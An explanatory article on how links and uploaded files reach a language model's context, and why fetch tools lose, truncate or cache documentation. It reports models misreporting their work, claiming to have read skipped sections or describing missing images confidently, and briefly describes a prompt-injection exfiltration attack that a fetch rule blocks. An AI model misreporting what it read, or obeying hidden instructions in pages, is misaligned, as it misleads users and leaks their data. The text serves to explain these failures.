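# Why uploaded documents make language-model answers about software more accurate than links

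## What a model receives when given a link or a file

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Programmers use these models, through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write code and to answer questions about software libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that other programs use. A library usually comes with documentation that lists what it can do and explains how to use it. A programmer can paste a link to this documentation into the conversation or upload the documentation as a file. People who upload the file tend to get better results than those who paste the link, who often get code that looks right but fails when they run it. The two actions look similar on screen but can give the model very different amounts of text.

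### Tokens, context and memorised knowledge

Models read and write text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token of English at about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives about 3.5 characters per token for its Claude models.

The context is all the text a model has in front of it for one answer. The user types only some of it. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, it includes standing instructions from the product's developer, every message so far, any attached documents, descriptions of the tools the model may use, whatever those tools have returned, and the answer itself as it grows. The context window is the maximum size of the context. Anthropic's recent models have a window of a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context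 affects Claude's performance and cost*.

Training comes earlier and involves far more text. Developers have the model predict the next word in a vast collection of documents and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Anthropic describes the ability to recite facts as a side effect of this process. After training, the model keeps the parameters but has no copy of the documents to consult. Its memorised knowledge is whatever it can produce from the parameters alone, with no source in the context. Research papers call this parametric knowledge. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) contrast it with contextual knowledge, which is information in text supplied with the question. They acknowledge in a footnote that "knowledge" may be too human a word for a network that predicts tokens, but they keep it because it is useful and common in the literature.

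A model's memorised knowledge ends where its training data ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page of specifications, lists June 2026 as the end of that model's training data, September 1, 2026 as its release date, and September 1, 2027 as its earliest retirement date. The training data therefore doesn't cover a library change made in July 2026, though programmers may keep asking the model about that library for more than a year. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives earlier end dates, from August 2023 to January 2026, for seven older models.

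### An invented library that changed

A library's API (application programming interface) is the set of named functions, parameters and addresses through which other programs use it. An API call names one function and supplies a value for each parameter the function needs. The names must match exactly. A human reader will accept "bill the customer" for "charge the customer", but a computer given the wrong function name stops with an error.

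Take a payments library called Tarnpay. The library is invented, and so are the answers that models give about it here. In version 3, a program that wants to take 25 euros from a customer makes this call, with the amount in cents:

```
charge(amount=2500, currency="EUR")
```

Version 4 renames the function and adds a required parameter, a unique label that prevents a second payment if the program accidentally sends the same request twice:

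```
create_payment(amount=2500, currency="EUR", request_id="order-1881")
```

Under the convention in *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a jump from version 3 to version 4 means that the API includes a change that is incompatible with code written for version 3. The convention also lets documentation serve as the declaration of the API, so a programmer can treat version 4's documentation as the authority on what version 4 accepts.

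Suppose the model's training data ended while version 3 was current. Years of tutorials, forum answers and published programs used `charge`, and none used `create_payment`. A programmer who has just installed version 4 asks how to take a payment of 25 euros with it.

### What a link contains

A link is a string of characters that identifies something, usually a web page. *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)* (Berners-Lee, Fielding and Masinter, 2005), the internet standard that defines such addresses, states that "access to the resource is neither guaranteed nor implied" by the address. The standard gives the example of two colleagues in a pub, Kim and Sam. Kim writes an address on a napkin, and Sam takes it home and types the address into a computer, which retrieves the page. Until the computer retrieves the page, Sam has only its address.

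A language model that receives only a link has the page's address but not its text. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, a 40-character address is about ten tokens, perhaps more, since the rule is for ordinary English. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* estimates that a large page of documentation is about 25,000 tokens, which is some 2,500 times as long as the link.

A model can only produce text, so it needs a separate program, called a fetch tool, to download the page behind a link. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." When a fetch tool is available, the model can write a short structured request containing the address. The tool, running on the developer's computer or the provider's servers, then downloads the page and adds all or part of its text to the context, and the model continues writing from there. A sample usage record in Google's *URL context*,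 the documentation for one such tool, shows 27 tokens of user input and 10,309 tokens added by the tool.

The address also stays the same when the page behind it changes. Berners-Lee and colleagues call such references "late-binding", meaning that the content returned depends on when the link is opened. A link to Tarnpay's "latest" documentation would have led to version 3 last year and leads to version 4 today.

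### Four ways of asking the same question

The programmer's question can reach the model in four situations, and the context differs in each.

| What the user supplies | What the context holds about version 4 | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | The number 4 in the question | The old call, `charge` |
| A link, with no fetch tool | The number 4 and the words in the address | The old call, perhaps presented as version 4, or a statement that the model cannot open links |
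| A link, with a fetch tool | Whatever text the tool returned | `create_payment` with `request_id` if that passage came back, otherwise probably the old call |
| The documentation as a file | The text of the file, or passages from it | `create_payment` with `request_id` |

With no source, the model has only its memorised knowledge of Tarnpay, which is of version 3. The answer reads plausibly because the old call is a good prediction of what text about taking payments with Tarnpay looks like. A programmer who had never used version 3 would find nothing in the wording to suggest that the call is out of date.

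A link that no program opens has only a small effect on the answer, because the model still receives the words in the address as tokens. An address that contains "v4" makes the model more likely to describe its code as written for version 4, but doesn't make the code more accurate. If the address happens to end in "create-payment", the model receives the function's new name, and the answer may well use the right function but omit `request_id`. That call also fails, though the correct name makes it look even more as if the model had read the page.

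A model with a fetch tool can answer correctly if it requests the page and the page contains the relevant passage. But a programmer may paste the address of the documentation's front page, which contains a welcome message and a list of topics. Google says its tool retrieves only the addresses in the request and does not follow links inside a page. Such a tool would add the title "Taking payments" to the context but none of the text on that topic's page, so the model would still have only version 3 to draw on. A tool may also cut a long page short or return a stored copy that is older than version 4. These behaviors vary by product.

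Uploading a file removes the download step because the user already has the text. The product extracts the text from the file and places it in the context. Pasting the text into a message has the same effect. Tarnpay's documentation, at 25,000 tokens, would fill a fortieth of a million-token window. For larger collections, a product may use retrieval, in which a program selects passages that seem relevant to the question and places only those in the context. Anthropic observes that the value of retrieval depends on what the program retrieves. If a passage included the new function's name but ended before the sentence that makes `request_id` compulsory, the model would write a call that fails.

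If a fetch tool returns the complete page, the context holds the same documentation that an upload would have put there, and the two answers should be about equally good. Uploading a file has an advantage because fewer things can go wrong before the text reaches the model.

### Arrival and use

When an answer about Tarnpay is wrong, it helps to check separately whether the needed passage reached the model's context and whether the model used that passage instead of what it had memorised.

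A document has arrived only if the relevant passage is in the model's context. In the example, that passage is the few lines that give the new name and the required parameter. Those lines can be missing even when a product truthfully reports that it opened a link or shows the icon of an attached file. Anyone who can see the full context can check by searching it for `request_id`. The token count also helps: if a request containing a link used only 27 input tokens, no program fetched a page.

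It is harder to establish whether the model used the passage. Even with the full passage present, the model may still write `charge`, because the documentation conflicts with what it memorised and models do not always follow the documentation. Uploading the file again is unlikely to help in that case, whereas a better file or link could fix a missing passage. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can produce identical text from a document and from memory, so the wording of a correct answer does not reveal which one it came from.

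### Grounding and correctness

An answer is grounded in a source if the model based it on that text, so that a different text would have produced a different answer. The programmer could test this by editing the uploaded file so that every `request_id` reads `retry_label`, a name Tarnpay has never used, and repeating the question in a new conversation. A model that answers from the file will now write `retry_label`. In an example from Neeman and colleagues, a model is asked which country borders both Belarus and Romania and is given a passage in which "Brazil" replaces every "Ukraine". A model that answers "Ukraine" instead of "Brazil" is relying on memory rather than the passage.

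Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) define a faithful citation in a similar way in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. The cited document must be among those the model received, support the statement, and have had a causal effect on it. They also note that a model that had relied on a passage might fall back on memory or another document after someone alters the passage, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the original went unused. A changed answer also needs careful interpretation, because the same input can produce different outputs, as Anthropic warns of its own models. Repeating the test several times, with and without the edit, mostly separates the edit's effect from this variation.

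An answer about Tarnpay is correct if the call it gives works with the version the programmer has installed, wherever the model got the call. A grounded answer can therefore be wrong. If the programmer uploads the version 3 manual by mistake, a model that follows it will write `charge`, and if the version 4 manual misspells `request_id`, the model will probably copy the misspelling. In both cases the model has used its source as the user wanted, and the error comes from the source.

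An answer can also be correct without being grounded in the document it cites. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and given a document that names Berlin. The model may take the answer from the document, or it may produce "Berlin" from memory and cite the document because it contains the same answer, which they call being right for the wrong reason. The answer and citation look the same to the reader in both cases.

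Tarnpay's `currency` parameter kept its name from version 3 to version 4, so a model can answer a question about it correctly from the new manual or from memory. If a programmer uploads the manual and asks about `currency` to check that the upload worked, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model will also be right about `request_id`.

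## Tests in which the source never reached the model

A model that receives nothing from a source still has to respond, so it predicts what an answer to the question looks like. Answers about documents normally contain names, dates and numbers, so a fluent prediction contains them too. The model can also answer that it could not open the link. Researchers who withheld sources on purpose found that how often a model says this depends on its training and on how the user asks.

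### Four articles that did not exist

In March 2023 ChatGPT could not open links, though many users believed it could. The programmer Simon Willison, in *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet* (2023), showed how they came to believe this. He made up four addresses on the website of the magazine Ars Technica and asked ChatGPT to summarise the article at each one. The articles did not exist, so nothing in any summary could have come from them.

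ChatGPT refused three of the requests. One address ended in "Taylor-Swift-is-secretly-a-panda" and another described the singer discovering a new breed of panda; ChatGPT called both articles fictional. The third address described Swift arguing for science education and included the date March 2023, which ChatGPT took to be in the future. When Willison changed only the year, to 2021, ChatGPT wrote a full summary in which Swift had tweeted in support of science teachers during a national teaching conference and had earlier backed the March for Science.

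The address contained the magazine, the date, the person and the subject, and the model filled in what usually goes with them. Willison also gave the address to GPT-4, a newer model then in preview, which described an opinion piece that Swift had written for Ars Technica. The two summaries agree on the subject given in the address but disagree about what happened, which the address did not show.

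The refusals were misleading too. When ChatGPT turned down a story about a secret panda, it seemed to have checked the page, and Willison briefly wondered whether it had gained web access after all. When he pasted the address of a Google document that anyone with the link could open, ChatGPT asked for the text or a "publicly accessible link", although no link would have helped. To test whether a model is reading links, he suggests adding words to the address until it leads nowhere and asking again, because a model that still describes the page isn't reading it.

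In 2023 GPT-4 sometimes said that it couldn't open a link and sometimes made up the page's contents, and Willison could find no pattern. In August 2024 he added a note that ChatGPT could now browse, though other tools might still behave in the old way. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, notes that many requests from programs that call OpenAI's models directly still do not use browsing tools. For newer models, the closest measurements come from tests with missing images and broken tools.

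### Missing images and broken tools

OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. A model passes if it points out that there is no chart, and fails if it answers as though it had one. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the older model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 9% of the time. The GPT-5 figure is for the "thinking" version, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. In a second test, OpenAI asked questions that required browsing and made the browsing tool fail. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave results for two more models.

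| Model | Answered without the chart | Misled the user when browsing failed |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% or 89%, depending on the instructions | 9% |

GPT-5's low rates are partly due to training on the kind of failure these tests measure. OpenAI gave the model many tasks that it could not complete, including questions about missing images and tasks with disabled tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them.

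The improvement on missing charts did not last. OpenAI traced part of GPT-5.2's 89% to questions with strict answer-format rules, such as an instruction to output only an integer. A model that follows such a rule cannot mention that the chart is missing. With looser rules the rate fell to 54%, still well above GPT-5.1's 34%, so the format explains only some of the increase. The two reports also describe the measure slightly differently, so the rise from 9% to 34% is hard to interpret. A programmer who asks for "code only, no explanation" probably creates the same problem, because the explanation is where a model would normally say "I could not read the documentation".

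The broken-browser results are more consistent, and those tests more closely resemble pasting a link. But a tool that fails returns an error message, which enters the model's context. A bare link with no fetch tool produces no such message, so the 9% rate with a broken tool may be too optimistic for a bare link.

In *Mirage*, independent researchers Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates than OpenAI did for GPT-5. They wrote questions about images in 20 categories, from medicine to general knowledge, and supplied no images. They counted an answer as a "mirage" if it described the absent image without any sign of doubt. The models they tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions of the kind testers commonly use raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. OpenAI's 9%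 comes from one set of chart questions, and GPT-5's training may not have carried over to other sorts of image.

Models often invented very specific details, such as car number plates and expiry dates. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from several kinds of medical image without supplying any images, repeating the request 200 times for each kind. Its answers tended towards serious disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. They point out that a failed upload creates the same situation, because the user believes the model has the image and the model describes one anyway. The same could happen to a programmer whose documentation file failed to upload.

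OpenAI's later publications suggest uneven progress in noticing missing information. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 sought missing information on health questions much less than GPT-5.2 did, and lists this among the model's main weaknesses. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes that model as better than its predecessors at asking a focused question when the answer could change the outcome, but illustrates this with examples of everyday tasks, which are weaker evidence than a count of failures.

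### Correct answers without the source

A model can also correctly answer a question about something it never received. Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models on six widely used tests of image and video understanding, once with the images and once without. Without the images, the models kept on average 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy. They could often answer from the wording of the question, the answer options and general knowledge.

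The researchers trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the leading image models, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. The model had learned patterns in the questions, so its score shows that the test was a poor measure of the ability to interpret images.

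For someone asking about software, a working answer is therefore weak evidence that the model read a link, as with Tarnpay's unchanged `currency` parameter.

### Questions that presume something exists

A person who writes "summarise this article" assumes that the article exists and that the model has it. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested how much such assumptions matter. They built 62,411 plausible names for things that do not exist by recombining parts of real names, for example changing "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". They then searched a collection of 3.4 billion documents and discarded every name that appeared in it.

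Some of Jung and Gonen's questions asked whether the thing existed. Others asked what it meant, when it originated or where it took place, which presumes that it exists. They counted every answer as a hallucination, meaning an invented or unsupported statement, unless the model abstained. They tested 23 models, six of them on the full collection. Those six hallucinated on 16.2% of the questions about existence and 33.4% of the questions about meaning.

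The gap was wider for some newer models. On a sample of the invented terms, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash got 6.3% of existence questions and 41.6% of meaning questions wrong. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, set to reason briefly, the error rates were 4.1% and 54.8%, and the rate rose to 72.7% on questions about where the thing was discovered or took place. Larger models weren't reliably better either. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 invented meanings about twice as often as the 8-billion-parameter version.

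Jung and Gonen's abstract reports average rates as high as 86.7%, but the paper includes a higher average of 90.1%, for a small Gemma model on medical terms. The 86.7% figure is unrelated to o3's identical score on missing charts.

The models often gave the right answer when the question allowed for it, so ignorance alone cannot explain the errors. A model can easily answer "no" to "Does Tarnpay have a function called `refund_batch`?" But "Which parameters does `refund_batch` take?" requires a list, and a model can write a plausible one even for a function that doesn't exist. Jung and Gonen also suggest that questions about meaning have a much wider range of plausible answers than questions about dates.

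The models that most often declined to describe invented things also tended to decline more often when asked about common, real ones. Jung and Gonen checked 64 answers in which a model had declined, and 17.2% still contained false or invented claims about related subjects.

The test is relevant to documentation even though a library's functions do exist, because the models treated invented names much as they treated real names that are rare in public text. Names from little-known libraries are among the rare ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented names correlated at 0.78 with those for rare names and at 0.31 with those for common names. Jung and Gonen also noticed that web search often helped chatbots to abstain, probably because empty results are a sign that something is wrong.

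### Why training and scoring favour a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation. Some errors arise when a model first learns from text, and the usual ways developers score models then discourage it from admitting what it doesn't know.

The first part begins with a generous assumption, that the training text contains no false statements. Imagine sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors, from a pile that is half valid statements and half randomly chosen errors. Any language model can do this sorting. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above a certain threshold, which Kalai and colleagues set at one divided by the number of possible errors. A model that rarely generates errors puts little probability on them, so it will also sort well. It follows that where sorting is hard, generating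 must go wrong too. In symbols:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of possible errors. The first correction is small when possible errors far outnumber valid statements. The second, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary training tends to make δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

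Sorting is hardest for arbitrary facts. No rule connects a person's name to a birthday, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data can be used to estimate how many never appeared at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from this stage to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. Names in an API are partly arbitrary too. Tarnpay could have called its new parameter `payment_key`, and general knowledge about payments would not reveal that it chose `request_id`.

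A model could avoid all these errors by saying "I don't know". But developers refine a model after its first training and judge the result on standard tests, which rarely reward that answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for it. One of the nine was SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and the repair either passes the project's checks or fails them. Under such a rule, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

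Suppose a model has a 30% chance of correctly guessing Tarnpay's new function name on a test. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else, including abstaining, scores zero, guessing scores 0.3 points on average. Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence threshold t in the test and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is greater than t. The table gives the average score for a guess under different penalties.

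| Penalty for a wrong answer | 30% chance of being right | 80% chance of being right | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 point (t = 50%) | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 points (t = 75%) | −1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 9 points (t = 90%) | −6.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

(For a threshold of 75%, the paper's text gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

The argument also applies to models that can search the web. If a fetch tool returns nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess.

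### How far the explanation goes

Experiments in training support the idea that invented answers are partly a trained habit. OpenAI rewarded models for admitting failure before the fall from 87% to 9%, although o3 and GPT-5 also differ in many other ways. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers a more controlled comparison because it tests the same models before and after extra training. Across 15 training runs on 10 models, the rate of answers based on blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The paper's explanation differs slightly from that of Kalai and colleagues. It argues that ordinary training never pairs a blank image with a correct response, so a model has no opportunity to learn one. A gap in the training examples could therefore lead to confident inventions even if no test had rewarded guessing.

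A result from Asadi and colleagues fits the guessing account less well. When they told GPT-5.1 that the images were missing and asked it to guess, it was less accurate than when the question simply presumed an image. If the model had been making its best guess all along, asking it to guess should not have lowered its accuracy. The researchers suspect that the two kinds of prompt trigger different processes, but their only evidence is the models' answers.

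Some errors occur even though the model has the relevant knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of a scientist that fitted two similar people, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. The models chose the wrong person in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases, depending on the model and its settings. Many of these errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact separately. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to frequent associations in the training data, which can outweigh the details of a question. However, their mathematical model assumes that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. That assumption already contains much of the conclusion, so the experiments are more persuasive than the theorem.

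The outdated Tarnpay call raises a similar problem. A model trained on thousands of programs that use `charge` may give it a 95% chance of being right. Penalties for wrong answers would not make it abstain, because its confidence is above every threshold in the table. Kalai and colleagues explain well why a model guesses when its confidence is low, and their remedy addresses that case. When a model is highly confident in an outdated answer, it needs the new documentation, or at least some sign that its training data may be out of date.

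### What changes when a page arrives

When the source never reached the model, any description of it in the answer must be invented. This is no longer certain once the context contains a real page, even an incomplete one, because an answer alone does not show where its content came from. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore asks each question about an image with and without the image and compares the answers, but it treats the comparison only as an indirect sign of their origin.

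A model that detects an empty context may still miss an unsuitable source. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, the extra training eliminated invented answers about blank images. The remaining errors came from wrong images in the same field as the right one, such as an unrelated medical scan. The equivalent in software would be a page from the version 3 manual when the question is about version 4. Such a page has the right name and kind of content, and much of it is still true.

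The same training also made models decline some questions about valid images. A test that always withholds the source cannot detect this mistake, because every refusal counts as correct. A model that refused every question, even those about a manual the user had successfully uploaded, would get a perfect score.

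## How current products read links and uploaded files

The researchers in those tests withheld the whole source, but in everyday use a source can also arrive with parts missing. For a link, the model requests the page, a fetch tool downloads it and converts it to plain text, and the product may then shorten the text or have a second model summarise it. Any of these steps can lose the few lines a programmer needs. An uploaded file skips the request and the download but can still lose text in the later steps.

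Anthropic has two fetch tools that treat the same page very differently. One is part of the Claude API, which other companies' programs use to access Claude models. The other is part of Claude Code, a coding agent. A coding agent is a model that works on a software project in repeated steps and chooses which files and tools to use.

### Requesting the page

A fetch tool works only if someone has switched it on. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, administrators have been able to turn off fetching for their whole organisation since October 20, 2026, and API requests that include the tool then fail with an error. OpenAI warns developers using one of its agent-building services that asking for a search in the prompt does not turn on a search tool they have left out.

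Even with the tool on, the model chooses whether to use it. Anthropic says that Claude fetches the page when asked to summarise an article at a given address, but answers a general question about good API design directly. OpenAI's current search tool also leaves the choice to the model, though an older interface always searches first. A model with a working tool may still answer "How do I take a payment in Tarnpay 4?" from memory, because the question names a product but no page. Pasting the link makes the model more likely to fetch the page.

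The Claude API tool fetches only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, including those on pages it has fetched. Willison (2025) explains that this blocks a common attack, in which hidden instructions tell a model to send private data to an attacker's site by writing the data into a web address and fetching it. If a programmer pastes a link to the front page of Tarnpay's documentation, Claude can find the address of "Taking payments" there and fetch that page next. Google's tool, used on its own, would read only the front page.

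The same rule can also prevent agents from reading documentation. Since October 7, 2026, agents in Anthropic's service for hosted agents have been unable to open an address that appears only in an attached document. If a user attaches a file of links to documentation pages, the agent can't open them until the user puts the addresses in a message.

### Downloading it

A programmer's browser may be signed in to a company's private documentation site, but the provider's server is not. Google advises users to check that a page needs no login or payment. Its tool also can't open Google Docs or addresses on the user's own computer or private network. According to Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, a November 2026 Chinese version of the documentation for the Claude API's web fetch tool, that tool rejects addresses longer than 250 characters. It also follows robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website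 that automated programs should not visit.

When a download fails, the Claude API gives the model a short error code and the model carries on with its answer. Whether the user learns of the failure depends on the model, as OpenAI's tests with broken browsing tools showed. Anthropic says that before version 2.1.212, Claude Code could pass an error message from an overloaded server to Claude as if it were the content of the page.

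A successful download can also return an old page. To save time, fetch tools keep copies of pages, called caches, and the makers use them differently:

| Tool | Which copy the tool returns |
|---|---|
| Gemini API | A stored copy if Google has one, otherwise the live page |
| Claude API | Possibly a stored copy, unless the developer turns the cache off |
| Claude Code | A copy up to 15 minutes old, by default |
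| OpenAI web search | Live access by default, stored pages only if the developer chooses |

*The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool* (2026) describes a case in which Claude likely read an outdated copy of a web page. A writer at Classmethod, a Japanese technology company that resells Claude, asked Claude about a new type of table in Slack. Claude gave limits of 101 rows and 10,000 characters. ChatGPT gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters, which matched Slack's documentation. Claude had linked to the correct page, but it kept attributing the old limits to the official documentation even after the writer switched models and asked again.

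The writer blames the cache but did not see the text the tool returned, so this is a guess. Slack had added the table only recently, so memorised figures are a less likely explanation. The writer found no setting in the ordinary Claude app to bypass the cache, although the API has one.

### Converting it to text

Most web pages arrive as HTML, which mixes the text with menus, links and layout instructions, so a fetch tool has to extract the useful text. Some pages arrive nearly empty, with a JavaScript program that a browser runs to fill them in. A tool that doesn't run the program gets only the nearly empty page. In August 2026, Anthropic still warned that the Claude API tool did not support such pages. The November version omits the warning, but the tool may still not run JavaScript.

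In 2026, a project called Agent Ecosystem Testing measured what fetch tools returned. Its *Methodology* describes two ways of testing the Claude API. In one, the testers asked Claude to fetch a page and describe what it received. In the other, a script took the returned text directly from the API's response and counted the characters. The second method is more reliable. For example, Claude estimated that one short page had about 14,000 characters, but the script counted 25,925.

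Menus made up much of the text that Claude's web fetch tool retrieved. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Raw* reports that 81% of the text from a short page came before the first heading, as did 97.5% of the text from a long page. The testers counted everything before the first heading as menus and similar clutter, which would be wrong for a page that opens with useful text. The testers' script found no layout code in any test.

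The short page was also available in Markdown, a simple text format that many documentation sites offer alongside HTML. The Markdown version had 6,024 characters, and its first heading came after 314 of them. The model therefore received less than a quarter as much text, nearly all of it documentation.

These figures come from only two pages, one of them in two formats. Menus can take up most of a result, but two pages are too few to estimate a typical share for documentation sites.

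### Cutting it to length

Clutter matters more when a tool cuts the page short, because the menus usually come first. In one test, the Claude API tool stopped in the middle of a word after 20,696 characters, although the testers had set no limit. This was probably the same page that was 97.5% clutter, in which case only about 500 of those characters were documentation.

The project summarises this as a default limit of about 20,700 characters, but its own results don't quite fit a fixed limit, since the short page came back at 25,925 characters. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Platform Comparisons* also mentions a possible limit of about 100 kilobytes (KB) on page content, or roughly 100,000 characters of English text. A limit applied before the tool removes the layout code could produce results of different lengths, though nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed how the tool works.

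The testers also set a maximum of 5,000 tokens, received 17,186 characters, and concluded that the setting was very imprecise. They seem to have compared tokens with characters. Anthropic's documentation of the tool gives a ratio of about four characters per token, so 17,186 characters is about 4,300 tokens, which is much closer to the setting than they thought.

The reason for missing text is easy to mistake. On a long tutorial page, Claude received the title, a notice and a placeholder for a menu, but none of the code examples for Python, Java and other languages. Claude's explanation was that the examples needed JavaScript. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* accepts this, whereas *Platform Comparisons* concludes that the explanation concealed the length limit. Both causes may have contributed. The remedy depends on the cause, since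 a shorter page would get round a length limit but would not help if the tool can't run JavaScript.

### Having another model read it

The Claude API tool normally places the text of a linked page directly in the model's context. Newer versions also let Claude write a short program that filters the page first, which saves tokens but may discard relevant text.

According to Anthropic, when Claude Code reads most web pages, Claude asks a question about the page, a separate model call reads it, and Claude receives the answer rather than the full text. For users who sign in with an ordinary Claude account, recent versions use a helper agent to read the page, by default with a model from the smaller Haiku family.

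Suppose Claude Code prompts the reading model with "Which function takes a payment in version 4?" The reading model correctly returns `create_payment`. Because the prompt didn't cover required parameters, Claude then writes a call without `request_id`, and the code fails even though the page was complete and up to date.

In its documentation from September 2026, Anthropic called this design "lossy" and warned that an answer saying a page doesn't mention something may only mean that Claude didn't ask about it. It suggested asking Claude to fetch the page again with a more specific question, or to download the unprocessed page with a command-line program. Users of the terminal version can press Ctrl+O to see Claude's question and the answer it received, and check whether `request_id` reached Claude.

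Shilkov's *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) describes an earlier version in more detail, based on watching the program run in October 2025. The program converted the page to Markdown, cut the result to 100 KB and sent it to a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, with an instruction to answer concisely and quote no more than 125 characters at a time. The new Tarnpay call, at 68 characters, would fit in one quotation, but a longer code example might not. The instruction exempted open-source software, and Anthropic may have changed it since.

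Shilkov could only guess at the reasons for the design. Small summaries cost less and leave more of the context for the project's code. They may also give some protection against malicious instructions hidden in a page, because an attacker would have to get them past two models.

### Six products compared

Agent Ecosystem Testing also examined Gemini's URL context tool, OpenAI's web search and three coding tools: Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Windsurf.

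| Product | How the text reaches the model | Limit found in the 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | As a document in the context, with optional filtering | About 20,700 characters on one page |
| Gemini API | Added before the model begins its answer | No length limit found; 20 addresses per request |
| OpenAI web search | As search results and opened pages | No length limit found |
| Cursor | Text with menus removed, by several methods | From 28 KB to more than 240 KB |
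| GitHub Copilot | Excerpts chosen for relevance, or the raw page | No length limit found |
| Windsurf | Numbered sections that the model opens one by one | No limit on the download, but incomplete reading of long pages |

Tarnpay's 25,000-token manual is about 100 KB. Cursor's shortest result would contain just over a quarter of it, and its longest would contain all of it. Cursor chooses the method itself, so a programmer who pastes the same link twice may get a correct call the first time and an outdated one the second.

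A product may leave out parts of a page even when testing finds no length limit. GitHub Copilot's main tool returned excerpts, sometimes in the wrong order, and marked where it had left text out. Windsurf gave the model a list of sections, usually with short summaries. Models tended to open every section when there were fewer than about 14, but only a few when there were more than 50. They often reported having read everything even when they had skipped sections.

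The testers confirmed that a Gemini request with 21 addresses fails outright instead of silently dropping one. Google's documentation lists PDF files as supported and YouTube as unsupported, but in the tests PDF files failed and a YouTube address succeeded. Some of these results rest on very few attempts. In Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Gemini’s URL Context Tool, Gemini-interpreted*, two of three attempts to fetch a JSON file failed because the testers had used up their free daily allowance.

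OpenAI's tool is mainly for searching, but reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can also use it to open a page and look for words in it. Developers can ask for a small, medium or large amount of material from the results, but OpenAI says this setting does not set an exact number of tokens. The tool is limited to a context window of 128,000 tokens, even when the model's own window is larger.

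Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw* describes tests of GPT-4o with a preview version of OpenAI's web search tool. The testers couldn't see the text that the tool gave the model, but they could see the search queries. Some queries contained dates from the model's training period, although the tests took place in 2026. If a library had changed since then, such a query could favour the old documentation. But OpenAI now recommends a newer version of the tool with GPT-6.2 Astra, which may write better queries.

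### What happens to an uploaded file

A successful upload does not guarantee that the whole file is in the context either. ChatGPT accepts text documents of up to 2 million tokens on free and paid plans, according to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, but a file of that size would not fit even in a million-token window.

OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes how ChatGPT processes an uploaded file on the plan for large organisations. ChatGPT extracts the text and places up to 110,000 tokens directly in the context. If a single document is longer, the first 110,000 tokens go in and the rest goes only to a search index, from which ChatGPT can retrieve passages that match a query. Tarnpay's manual would fit easily within the 110,000-token limit.

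Several files have to share the space. If together they exceed 110,000 tokens, ChatGPT first divides 55,000 tokens equally among them. It then divides the other 55,000 in proportion to how much of each file is left. Suppose the programmer uploads Tarnpay's manual with two longer ones, for a bank's API and an accounting system:

| Manual | Length in tokens | Equal share | Proportional share | Placed in the context |
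|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnpay | 25,000 | 18,333 | 1,497 | 19,830 (79%) |
| Bank | 100,000 | 18,333 | 18,333 | 36,667 (37%) |
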